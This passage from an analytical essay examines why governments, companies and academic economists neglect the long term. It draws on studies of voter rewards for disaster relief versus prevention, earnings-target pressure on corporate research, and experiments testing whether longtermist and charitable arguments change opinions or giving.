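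0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion = $49.4 million

Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, and 1% of that is $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. A levee keeps working after that, so adding the benefits in later cycles, with 4% interest and 6% wear a year, raised the estimate to about $15.

The figure is rough, because the standard error on the 0.105 is 0.042, which by itself would put the value of a dollar anywhere between about $3 and $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably do less good than those the government chose first. Still, even $3 is a good return on $1.

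Voters' reasons for ignoring preparedness are less clear. Healy and Malhotra found little sign of impatience in the usual sense, although their paper's title calls voters "myopic". Voters responded about as strongly to relief over the three years before an election as to relief in the final year alone. They also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem isn't only that a successor gets the credit. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending is for shared purposes, so voters may prefer money in their own hands to public works.

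Presidents seem to have understood which kind of spending wins votes. A county that had given the president's party one more percentage point of the vote at the previous election received about 1.8% more relief money, but no more preparedness money. Officials at the federal disaster agency, FEMA, told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief had grown partly because criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew focused on failures to help victims.

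### But voters say they want prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters care only about disaster relief. Healy and Malhotra had inferred what voters wanted from how they voted, whereas Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When respondents had to choose which should come first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. A follow-up survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds, also found a strong preference for prevention, although support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale.

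People often agree with whatever sounds responsible, so the researchers tested in several ways how firm the support for prevention was. Before mentioning prevention, they asked respondents to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. The researchers also gave respondents nine reasons for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for prioritising prevention averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the case for it and 0.72 among those who had also read the case for relief. Support for prioritising relief fell by a similar amount, from 0.61 to 0.55.

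They then described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Compared with not increasing spending, spending more on prevention raised the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

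This evidence covers only what people say, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters, 11 of them referendums that a legislature had put on a general-election ballot. Voters passed nine of the 11 (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums in a similar period. That gap amounts to less than one referendum, but the result counts against the idea that voters reject paying for prevention.

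### How both findings can be true

Healy and Malhotra recorded how people voted when most of them probably didn't know how much preparedness money their county had received, whereas Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent and then asked how they would vote. Voters who value prevention can't reward it if they never hear of it, and newspapers cover floods much more than levees that hold.

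Distrust is another likely reason. In a theoretical model by Gailmard and Patty, voters can't tell whether a prevention project was needed, and corrupt politicians can profit from the contracts, so voters treat prevention spending as a bad sign even though they want to be safe from floods. Voters may also doubt that the project will work. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) tested this doubt in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Villagers chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament, whose records on disasters varied at random. When villagers knew only that a candidate had made an effort, they rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness, but they valued preparedness that was known to have worked about as much as relief that had worked. Hartmann found no evidence that suspicion of corruption caused the difference, so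 doubt about results is the likelier explanation in Malawi.

This matters for the American figures because Gilens and colleagues defined prevention as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster". Anyone who takes that wording literally is comparing a disaster that never happens with help after one that does. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021), which reports an earlier survey, used the weaker phrase "preparing for disasters" and asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between that and relief. The median answer gave 48% to preparedness. That split is much more even than 69% to 20%, but it still gives preparedness a far larger share than the government did. Federal agencies spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. Support for preparedness also changed with what people learned about its cost and effectiveness. Respondents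 who were more patient in general wanted more of it, but having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference.

Politicians may also misread voters. Gilens and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators respond to what they think voters want, but remain more willing to spend on relief. An official who expects no credit for a levee has little reason to publicise it, so voters don't hear of it and give no credit. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Short, one of the researchers on the 2021 and 2023 surveys, tells officials they are wrong to assume voters will punish them for spending on prevention.

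California's Proposition 1E shows how much support for disaster prevention depends on timing. In 2006, 64% of voters approved the measure, which let the state borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. A poll two weeks earlier had found support from about 60% of those with an opinion, which Gilens and colleagues take as a sign that people vote as they tell pollsters they will. Healy and Malhotra point out that experts had warned about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, but that the state acted on a large scale only afterwards. Concern faded quickly even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as the top concern, though the questions were not identical.

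Gilens and colleagues are probably right that most Americans would like more prevention. But politicians' incentives depend less on what voters would like than on what they will notice and remember on polling day, and the surveys don't overturn Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters don't reward preparedness. That finding covers only presidential elections up to 2004. Healy and Malhotra also found no reward for senators or governors, but their Senate estimates were too imprecise to settle the matter.

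### What politicians think voters want

If elections make politicians short-sighted, the effect should be strongest just before a vote. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2024), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, tested this over three years by asking more than 1,500 elected politicians to choose between short-term and long-term solutions to a local problem. Politicians were less willing to choose the long-term solution when it cost more in the short run, but the researchers found no evidence that their choices depended on how close they were to the next election.

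The politicians who thought that voters focus on the long term were much more likely to choose the long-term solution than those who thought voters focus on the short term. This doesn't prove that the belief causes the choice, since a politician who prefers quick results anyway may find it comfortable to think that voters demand them. But it does fit with the mistaken beliefs of the state legislators. Lucas, Sheffer and Loewen surveyed more than 2,000 local politicians in Canada and the United States for *Are politicians democratic realists?* and found that they also disagree a good deal about how voters behave. They can't all be right, so some are presumably turning down long-term projects that their voters would have accepted.

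In the three-year study, local politicians in Canada made a hypothetical choice about infrastructure, so none of them risked losing a seat over it. A national leader deciding whether to raise fuel taxes a month before an election has more to lose. Studies of real decisions give mixed results. Ogami cites research in which democracies passed fewer climate laws in election years, and another study in which ruling parties in 125 countries produced fewer environmental laws in the year before a legislative election. But a study of wealthy countries found no effect of election years on carbon emissions. In the US House of Representatives, members of both parties were more likely to vote for environmental bills before an election, including members with large donations from oil and gas companies, who voted against such bills at other times. As an election approached, these members were influenced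 less by donors and more by voters, who wanted more environmental protection than the donors did.

The length of a term may matter more than the time left in it. *Fiscal policy and politicians' term length* (Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin, 2025) compares American states before and after they moved from two-year to four-year terms for governors, which many did at different dates between 1937 and 2008. Longer terms reduced state spending and revenue by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP each. Much of the spending cut was in current spending, and the reduction was concentrated in states where the governor expected a close race for re-election. Governors who face frequent and close elections therefore seem to spend more on the present. These results don't show whether longer terms also lead governors to invest more in the future.

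### When governments do invest

Democracies do build dams, reform pensions and tax petrol. Ogami's review identifies several conditions that make such decisions more likely, but few of them hold in every study.

Electoral safety can make governments less short-sighted, because a party that expects to win comfortably can risk losing some votes over a policy whose benefits come later. Alan Jacobs found this pattern in the history of pension reform in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States, and petrol taxes also tend to be higher in rich democracies where elections are less competitive. But House Republicans who had won their last election narrowly were more likely than others to cast pro-environmental votes as the next one approached. Competition pushes politicians towards what they think voters want, so it harms the future only where voters are short-sighted or politicians believe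 they are.

Another condition is power-sharing. Where coalition governments are common, a party that gives something up today can expect to have a say when a later government considers undoing the deal. Swedish local politicians saw less conflict between long-term investment and winning elections when they thought a reversal was unlikely. This may be the most important condition for policies that have to last for decades, such as emissions cuts.

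Compensation reduces opposition from people who would otherwise lose. American legislators whose districts have many jobs in carbon-intensive industries tend to vote against carbon taxes, but less so where unemployment benefits are generous. Germany agreed to stop burning coal by 2038 after a commission that included affected groups arranged large payments to coal regions and companies. Compensation requires money, and governments short of money tend to cut infrastructure and research while protecting education and childcare, which produce results sooner.

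Publicity can help too. In an experiment by Mullin and Hansen, telling local officials in the United States that a newspaper had reported an infrastructure failure made those who had faced an opponent at their last election more willing to raise fees for repairs. Here the threat of losing office, usually blamed for short-termism, made officials more willing to invest, because they expected voters to know why the money was needed.

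Voters also need to trust the government. In experiments by Jacobs and Matthews, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for infrastructure when the rules made it hard for politicians to spend the money on something else. In their earlier experiments on pension reform, the policy's complexity and distrust of government reduced support more than impatience did. Cuts to other programmes can also reduce support. Many Europeans who favour spending more on education change their minds if the money has to come from pensions or unemployment benefits.

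Most of this evidence concerns benefits that arrive within a few years or decades. In a Finnish experiment by Christensen and Rapeli, people accepted policies with benefits 5 to 10 years away, but support dropped significantly when the benefits were 20 to 30 years away, and trust in politicians made no difference. Many respondents could expect to be alive in 30 years. The benefits of a policy for 2300 are about nine times as far away, and no one alive today would receive them, which is why some scholars want offices or representatives to speak for future people.

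### Patient members, impatient group

A government can also put off what it wants to do for a reason unrelated to elections. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, prove that a group can be present-biased even if none of its members is. It is enough for the members to differ in patience and for the group to try to maximise the sum of their welfare.

Imagine a council of two exponential discounters, one with a yearly discount factor δ of 1 and the other with a δ of 0.5. The council averages their views with equal weight.

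| Years from now | Patient member | Impatient member | Council's average | Council's yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5625 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.999 |

The council discounts heavily over the first year and hardly at all by the tenth. The impatient member's weights shrink so fast that the average soon depends almost entirely on the patient member's.

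Suppose the council can build a barrier that costs 10 units and brings 12.5 units of benefit a year later. Building now is worth −10 + 0.75 × 12.5 = −0.625, so the council declines. Building next year is worth −0.75 × 10 + 0.625 × 12.5 = +0.31, so it approves a plan to do that. A year later, building at once is again worth −0.625, and the council postpones the barrier for another year. Ruth put off insulating her loft in the same way, but she was present-biased and neither councillor is.

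The problem is hard to fix by changing how a group makes decisions. An earlier version of *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows that if members differ in patience, any rule that respects their unanimous preferences and ranks options consistently over time must follow the preferences of a single member. Majority voting can produce cycles, in which one spending plan beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

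They also asked people in a laboratory to choose payments for other participants who differed in how steeply they discounted. About three-quarters of these planners made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. Similarly, an economist who pools the choices of many consistent people and treats them as one person will find present bias that none of them has. If people's discount factors were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average weight on a payment t periods away would be 1 / (1 + t), which is exactly hyperbolic.

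Averaging can explain why a government keeps postponing a barrier that it sincerely plans to build, but not why it would lack concern for 2300. The council in the table still gives a benefit in that year half the weight of a benefit today. Real governments give such a benefit far less weight, which suggests that few of the people whose views they average are as patient as the first councillor.

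## Do markets and careers punish long-term choices?

Stock markets and academic careers both punish some long-term choices. Companies cut research to reach profit targets, and young economists avoid questions that won't win them a permanent post. But the best estimate of what profit targets cost the whole economy is fairly small, and most of the payoffs companies give up would have come within years or decades.

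### Why a patient manager might cut research

Helen runs a company that makes pumps. Stock analysts expect it to report a $100 million profit for the last quarter of the year, but she can see it is heading for $97 million. She could cancel a research project that would cost $4 million this quarter and later bring in profits worth $6 million in today's terms. Cancelling it would therefore cost the company's owners $2 million.

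It would also raise the quarter's profit to $101 million, because American accounting rules make companies subtract research spending from profit immediately. Skipping $4 million of routine maintenance would have the same effect. Cancelling a $4 million machine that would have lasted ten years would add only about $100,000 to the quarter's profit, because companies spread the cost of a machine over its life.

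Helen's own interests favour cancelling the research. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, found that chief executives and finance chiefs whose companies narrowly met analysts' forecasts earned about 3.6% more than those whose companies narrowly missed. If Helen earns $5 million a year, that difference is $180,000. The median chief executive owned 0.66% of the company's shares in the data behind Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist's *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2014). If Helen owns the same share, she bears $13,200 of the owners' $2 million loss. She could cancel the project without being present-biased or impatient at all. Like a mayor who gets no credit for a flood barrier before the next election, she is responding to how other people judge her.

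### What executives say and what companies do

Many executives say they would sacrifice value to meet short-term earnings goals. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed senior finance staff at 401 American companies, and 78% said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings. Asked what a company might do if it looked likely to miss its target near the end of a quarter, about 80% chose cutting spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% chose delaying a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8% would alter accounting assumptions, perhaps because the Enron scandal had made any adjustment to the books look like fraud.

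Fear for their careers seemed to motivate executives more than bonuses did. More than three-quarters agreed that managers want to meet targets partly to protect their reputations, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Many thought meeting the target was the lesser evil, since missing it could sink the share price.

Only about a tenth of the executives the researchers approached took part. The 80% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can cut advertising that was a waste of money anyway. The 55% figure is better evidence because that option specified a loss, though a small one. In a follow-up paper, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal concluded that companies chasing earnings targets destroyed more value than recent high-profile frauds had.

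Company records fit the survey. Terry found that listed American companies were about 1.8 times as likely to narrowly meet a forecast as to narrowly miss it, which suggests that many adjust their results. At companies that had just met the forecast, research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less than at those that had just missed it, and patents grew more slowly over the next four years. Spending on buildings and equipment, which barely affects the current year's profit, did not clearly differ between the two groups. Terry warns that these comparisons can't show what meeting a target causes, but we would expect this pattern if many managers behaved like Helen.

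### Listed and private companies

Researchers can also detect the pressure by comparing companies listed on the stock market with similar private ones. Asker and colleagues matched listed American companies with private ones of about the same size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2011. The private companies' yearly additions to buildings, equipment and other fixed assets averaged 6.8% of their total assets, compared with 3.7% for the listed companies.

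Private companies also responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities. When sales growth was 10 percentage points higher, they raised investment by about 1.2% of their assets, compared with 0.3% for listed companies. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news and disappeared where prices don't react. This pattern is the study's best evidence that stock-market pressure is responsible, because other explanations, such as lazy managers, don't predict it.

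The findings don't extend to the largest listed companies. The top tenth by size responded to opportunities even more strongly than the private companies did, and most of the matched listed companies came from the bottom tenth. The database also lacked figures on research, the spending most at risk from earnings targets. The accounting trick that tempts Helen probably can't explain the whole gap in fixed investment, because cancelling a machine does little for this quarter's profit. Some private owners may also invest too much. Asker and colleagues cite a study by Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan, who found no productivity gains at American manufacturers after investors took them off the stock market.

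### How much it costs

Research cuts at individual companies need not harm the economy much, since a rival may do the research instead. Terry built a model of the whole economy to estimate the total effect. It assumes that managers like research for the prestige and for the larger company it brings, so if left alone they would spend more on it than is good for the owners. Boards therefore let managers suffer for missing profit targets, which keeps research spending down. In the model, this raises the value of the average company by about 1.25%.

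Society loses because other companies build on each company's inventions, and the inventing company's owners don't count that benefit. Terry estimates that without the targets, the American economy would grow by about 2.047% a year instead of 2%. The gain in people's welfare would be equivalent to consuming 1.1% more, which is close to economists' estimates of the welfare loss from inflation. When Terry changed the assumptions or the sample of companies, the lost growth ranged from 0.018 to 0.06 percentage points a year.

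The legal scholar Mark Roe thinks people greatly exaggerate the problem. In *Missing the Target* (2022), he accepts that some managers cut good projects but finds no resulting damage in the economy as a whole. If the stock market were holding back long-term investment, American research spending should have shrunk, but it has grown. Investment in equipment should have fallen further in the United States than in rich countries that rely less on stock markets, but it has not. Investors have also paid high prices for shares in technology companies such as Amazon years before they made much profit. When large companies buy back their own shares, the money can go to younger companies with better uses for it.

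Roe's evidence weighs strongly against the claim that short-termism is crippling the economy, but it can't rule out an effect as small as the one Terry estimates. A difference of 0.047 percentage points is too small to detect in national growth figures, and research spending can rise while remaining lower than it would otherwise have been. Terry's estimate doesn't support the claim of a crippled economy either, since it implies that earnings targets reduce growth only modestly.

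Roe also argues that critics blame short horizons for harm that comes from selfishness. A power company that planned fifty years ahead might still burn coal, because rising seas would harm other people rather than its shareholders. The loss in Terry's model similarly comes from owners ignoring benefits to outsiders.

### Would less frequent reports help?

On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, proposed letting listed companies file reports every six months instead of every three. Companies that switched could still announce quarterly results (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, 2026). The SEC has tried semiannual reporting before, and Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that offering a choice could make company reports less standardised.

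The campaign group Keep It Quarterly counts more than 200,000 public comments on the proposal, 99% of them against, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). People who comment are not a representative sample of investors, but professional bodies also object. The CFA Institute, which represents investment analysts, fears wider information gaps and higher costs, according to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026). The SEC had not adopted the change by 24 November 2026, when four accounting professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the agency overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

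Research on reporting frequency gives mixed results. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) studied American companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970, and found that investment fell substantially. Britain required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014, and Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) found that neither introducing nor dropping the requirement had a clear effect on investment. Fewer than a tenth of British companies had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015.

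The British result is probably the better guide, since the American plan is also optional and modern investors are used to quarterly figures. Terry's estimate supports the same conclusion, because it rests on analysts' forecasts of annual profits, which would continue whatever the filing timetable. Terry suggests changing how companies account for research or judging managers over longer periods, but warns that such changes might make company accounts less informative.

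### Careers in economics

Noy and Noy (2022) argue that academic economists contribute so little research on the distant future because of a preference for "hard" methods, meaning mathematical models and precise statistical evidence, over case studies, history and expert judgement. Their paper, *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025.

This preference shapes careers through five leading journals. Publishing in them improves an economist's chance of tenure, a permanent post, more than any other achievement, and their editors prize studies that isolate the effect of one cause. Such studies usually need large datasets, most of which go back only to the 1980s or 1990s. A young economist who wants to know how to prevent a catastrophe next century has no such data, and Noy and Noy call such research a bad career move for anyone seeking tenure.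 They think most economists would rather have a paper in a top journal than a large grant, so money doesn't easily change this.

Climate economics shows how the preference can affect the answers. William Nordhaus built an influential model in which the damage from warming, as a share of world output, is 0.00236 times the square of the temperature rise in degrees Celsius. That is about 2% at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C. The formula is simple to work with, but Noy and Noy object that it leaves out uncertainty about the damage and the small chance of a disaster.

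Noy and Noy describe their own profession and don't test their explanation against others. They consider that most economists may never have heard of longtermism, which could explain much of the profession's short-termism. They also admit that hard methods have made economists more careful about cause and effect, and that mathematical theory has served questions about saving and future generations well. Lack of interest can't be the full explanation, though, because most economists in a survey they cite (Andre and Falk 2021) wanted more research on important questions even if the evidence about causes was weaker. Many economists would prefer a different result, like voters who want disaster prevention that politicians don't provide.

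The pattern seems to have continued. In *Summary thread* (2025), an online discussion of the book, Shakked Noy writes that economists' research on artificial intelligence has grown enormously since 2022 but that most of it looks backwards or only a short way ahead. Some longer-term work has appeared, but not yet in the top journals. Noy and Noy suggest persuading senior economists first, because they edit the journals and no longer need tenure.

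### Years and decades, not centuries

Helen's horizon is short even for business. In Terry's data, about 12% of chief executives and finance chiefs leave each year, which implies an average stay of roughly eight years. The research they cut also loses value quickly. Terry uses an estimate that a company's stock of research loses about 35% of its value each year, which leaves about 12% after five years.

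Investors with much longer horizons would still have little reason to think about 2300. Suppose a company will earn the same profit every year forever, and investors discount it at 6% a year, the real return in Terry's model. Profits from the first fifty years make up about 95% of the company's value today, and a profit of $1 million in 2300 is worth about 12 cents. Even a stock market that valued every future profit correctly at that rate would give almost no weight to the people of 2300, and any harm they suffered would not appear in the company's profits.

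If Terry's growth gap persisted until 2300, output would be about 12% lower than it could have been. But if growth were 2% a year, which nobody can check that far ahead, people would still be more than 200 times as rich as they are today. Rising seas could harm them more than the lost output, and even a company with no earnings target would have no financial reason to prevent that harm.

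## What does moral argument achieve on its own?

Moral argument on its own usually changes people's opinions about the distant future a little and sometimes gets them to promise slightly more money. There is no good evidence so far that it makes them work harder for people in 2300, or that the change in opinion lasts. History is more encouraging, since Britain gave up a profitable slave trade after a campaign full of moral argument, but the campaigners also had other advantages.

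### A lecture on longtermism

*Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports three online experiments testing whether the case for longtermism persuades ordinary Americans. The case came from the philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues that future people count morally, that there may be a great many of them, and that we can make their lives better.

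In the first experiment, 1,033 people either spent about seven minutes reading four pages of the book, watched the first ten minutes of a lecture by MacAskill, or filled in a personality questionnaire as a control. Everyone then rated their agreement with longtermist statements from 0 to 100 and said how strongly they supported legal reform to protect future people.

The second experiment, with 969 people, kept the lecture and the questionnaire but asked the readers to spend at least three more minutes writing about what they had read. The researchers then told participants that one of them, drawn at random, would receive $10, and asked how much of it they would give to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that pays for work on humanity's long-term prospects.

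The third, with 844 people, left out the book and gave the control group a ten-minute Oxford philosophy lecture on another subject. Afterwards both groups could earn money for the same charity by doing the tedious number-searching task from the questionnaire studies.

The table shows how far each group differed from its control group.

| Experiment | Group | Agreement with longtermism | Other outcome |
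|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book | d = 0.21 | Support for legal reform: d = 0.06, within the range of chance |
| 1 | Lecture | d = 0.43 | Support for legal reform: d = 0.30 |
| 2 | Book and written reflection | d = 0.09, within the range of chance | Gift: d = 0.21 |
| 2 | Lecture | d = 0.21 | Gift: d = 0.19 |
| 3 | Lecture | d = 0.23 | Pages searched: d below 0.01 (p = 0.92) |

MacAskill's lecture raised agreement in every experiment, but the gains after the first experiment were only about half as large. In the third, people who had watched the lecture averaged 71.4 out of 100 and the control group averaged 66.1, so most of the agreement did not depend on the lecture. The lecture increased support for legal reform in questions about people living 1,000 or more years from now, but made no detectable difference in questions about people living in 100 years.

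In the second experiment, the readers' opinions hardly changed, yet they gave more than the control group, by about as much as the people who had watched the lecture. Syropoulos and colleagues think that argument changes beliefs and that beliefs then change behaviour, which fits the results for the lecture but not for the book. Perhaps someone who has just spent three minutes writing about future generations feels awkward about keeping the $10. Giving was also very cheap, since there was a single $10 prize for about a thousand people, and promising all of it cost each participant about one cent on average.

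Searching for numbers takes real time, and here the lecture made no difference. Both groups completed about 3.4 pages.

### The indirect effect on effort

Syropoulos and colleagues nevertheless report that the lecture had a significant indirect effect on effort, by way of people's beliefs. The calculation has two parts. The lecture raised agreement by 5.3 points, and across all participants each extra point of agreement went with about 0.04 more pages. Multiplying them gives

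5.3 × 0.04 = 0.21 pages

which is close to the paper's figure of 0.20.

The 5.3 points come from an experiment that randomly assigned people to lectures, but the 0.04 is only a correlation. People who agree strongly with longtermism may also be more conscientious, more generous or keener to please a researcher, and any of these traits would make them search more pages. A lecture that raises someone's rating by five points doesn't give them those traits. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups doesn't require assuming that the correlation is causal, and those groups did the same amount of work. If the lecture did add 0.2 pages by changing beliefs, it must also have reduced the number of pages by about as much in some other way.

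With 844 participants, the experiment makes it unlikely that the lecture's effect on effort is much larger than d = 0.14, but a smaller effect remains possible. Judging from the paper's other figures, an effect of 0.2 pages is a d of only about 0.05, and an experiment would need around 12,500 participants to detect it reliably.

The choice of control group affects how far the other results can be trusted. Someone who has just spent ten minutes listening to a serious lecturer may be in a more earnest mood than someone who has been rating their own personality, whatever the lecture was about. In the third experiment both groups had listened to a philosopher and the effect on agreement remained, so mood doesn't explain that effect. But nobody retested the effect on gifts with this better control group. Effort may have failed to rise because it is more demanding than a promise, or because the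 control group was better.

Even in a study that uses a matched lecture, people who are told they should help the future, and then get a chance to do so, can guess which answer the researchers want.

All these measurements also came within minutes of the lecture. Participants may have returned to their old opinions within days. They may also have kept thinking, bought the book and changed their minds further, in which case the experiments understate the effect. Syropoulos and colleagues say that only studies that follow participants over time can settle this.

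### Broken glass

In *The case for longtermism*, a paper on climate action, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) tested four tasks that had people work with the idea that future people matter, rather than just listen to a ten-minute lecture. About 2,140 Americans took part. Some imagined finding broken glass on a hiking trail and considered whether it mattered how soon somebody might step on it. Others wrote a letter from the year 2500 to the present, suggested solutions to three problems that they expected to be worse by 2500, or wrote a speech as head of a government committee for future generations. The control group went straight to the questions.

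Everyone then rated their responsibility to distant generations and decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to Trees for the Future, a charity the researchers described as protecting forests for future generations.

| Task | Felt responsibility | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| Broken glass | d = 0.63 | d = 0.14 |
| Committee speech | d = 0.45 | within the range of chance |
| Letter from 2500 | d = 0.39 | within the range of chance |
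| Problems and solutions | d = 0.30 | within the range of chance |

The broken-glass task produced one of the largest changes of opinion in this research but only a small change in giving, about 45 cents after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The evidence for that change in giving is weak, because its p-value was 0.028 and a researcher who tests four tasks at once should usually require a value below about 0.0125. The other three tasks clearly made people feel more responsible but did not detectably increase their giving.

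Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, used the glass and the committee speech again, with 8,775 people in three studies. Their version of the glass exercise involves more than argument, because its reasoning about consistency depends on picturing a hurt child. Participants imagine dropping a water bottle on a forest path and then hearing a child coming the same way, and are asked whether they would pick up the pieces. They read that it doesn't matter whether the child cuts herself in a week, a decade or a century. They then read three longtermist principles and write about what they could do for those who come later.

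In the first study, participants could give as much moral concern as they liked to each of 30 kinds of being, and both tasks raised concern for future people (d ≈ 0.25). The next study was a harder test because participants had only 100 points of concern to share out, so giving more to future generations meant giving less to others. Both the glass task (d = 0.16) and the speech task (d = 0.22) still raised the points given to future generations.

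The points came at the expense of family and friends, not strangers or people in need. Americans gave people close to them 65.9 of their 100 points in the control group, 62.8 after the glass exercise and 61.4 after the speech. This is modest evidence against some critics' fear that concern for the far future takes attention away from today's poor.

In the last study, 5,605 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom either did the glass exercise or did nothing. The exercise raised agreement with longtermist statements by 6 points out of 100. It also raised the share of moral concern people gave to future generations from 10.2 to 11.2 points (d = 0.11), an increase that was statistically significant in three of the five countries. Agreement rose more because it required no trade-off, whereas giving more concern to future generations meant giving less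 to others, such as a sister or a friend.

Even that one point may not have gone to the distant future. Law and colleagues combined the points for people living within the next 100 years with those for people living later, so some of the gain may have gone to participants' own grandchildren. They did not measure behaviour. The committee speech also seems to have driven people away, since only 26% of those who finished the second study had done it, compared with the third or so expected by chance. Those who stayed may have been the ones who liked the subject.

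The statistics also don't show that a sense of duty to the future widens people's moral concern. When Law and colleagues ran the calculation in the other direction, with wider concern producing the sense of duty, it worked about equally well.

### Arguments for giving to the poor

Researchers have studied arguments for charity longer than arguments for posterity, and the results are similar. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) told Americans that they might win an extra $100 and asked how much of it they would give to an effective charity for the world's poor. Some first read a version of an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer, a co-author of the paper, that a faraway child matters as much as a child drowning in a shallow pond nearby, whom nearly everyone would save. They also read that we favour nearby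 children because our ancestors evolved in small groups, which doesn't justify doing so. Others saw a photograph of a single child in need.

People who read nothing gave $35.66 on average. The argument raised this to $41.83 and the photograph to $45.51, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing people both did no better than showing them one. The argument's effect size was about d = 0.19, similar to that of MacAskill's lecture on gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund. The result is borderline, because Lindauer and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look only for an increase and so reach significance more easily.

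In other experiments, stories did better than arguments. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, ran four experiments in which every version of a story about a child helped by donations raised giving, but only some philosophical arguments did. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, found that a Singer-style argument raised giving compared with no appeal, but the testimony of one named recipient raised it more than anything else they tried. Participants who saw figures on a programme's effectiveness gave about the same whether the figures showed it to be excellent or barely useful, so they don't seem to have weighed the numbers.

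The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had failed several times to write an argument that increased charitable giving, so he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest for one. Entries could not use stories, real people or vivid descriptions. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, which they wrote with Kirstan Brodie and Jason Nemirow, reports tests of the 90 entries. Five promising entries raised gifts by about $1 out of a possible $10. The researchers then gave each of 8,982 people one of the 90 arguments and found that the successful ones mentioned children, named a specific result of giving, or stressed how much good a small sum could do.

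In preliminary figures from Schwitzgebel's *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024), the best argument drew an average donation of $4.88, against $3.40 for the rest. It included the claim that $5 buys a mosquito net for a child in a malaria-prone area. Appeals to self-interest did worse than average, at $3.22 against $3.49.

These results are awkward for longtermists. A campaigner for the people of 2300 can mention children, but can't promise that $5 will save one. What such a campaigner can say with most confidence is that people matter equally whenever they live, and the full analysis puts appeals to the equal worth of persons among the less effective features. (Schwitzgebel's preliminary figures had put appeals to equality at the top, but only four of the 90 arguments made them.)

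Very little of this research shows whether donors keep giving. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Want to Spark Charity?* (2020), Lindauer and colleagues suggest that rational appeals might produce more lasting change than emotional ones, and call for research to test this. One philosophy teacher, commenting on Schwitzgebel's figures, had seen several students start giving after reading Singer, but those the teacher followed up with had stopped once the semester ended.

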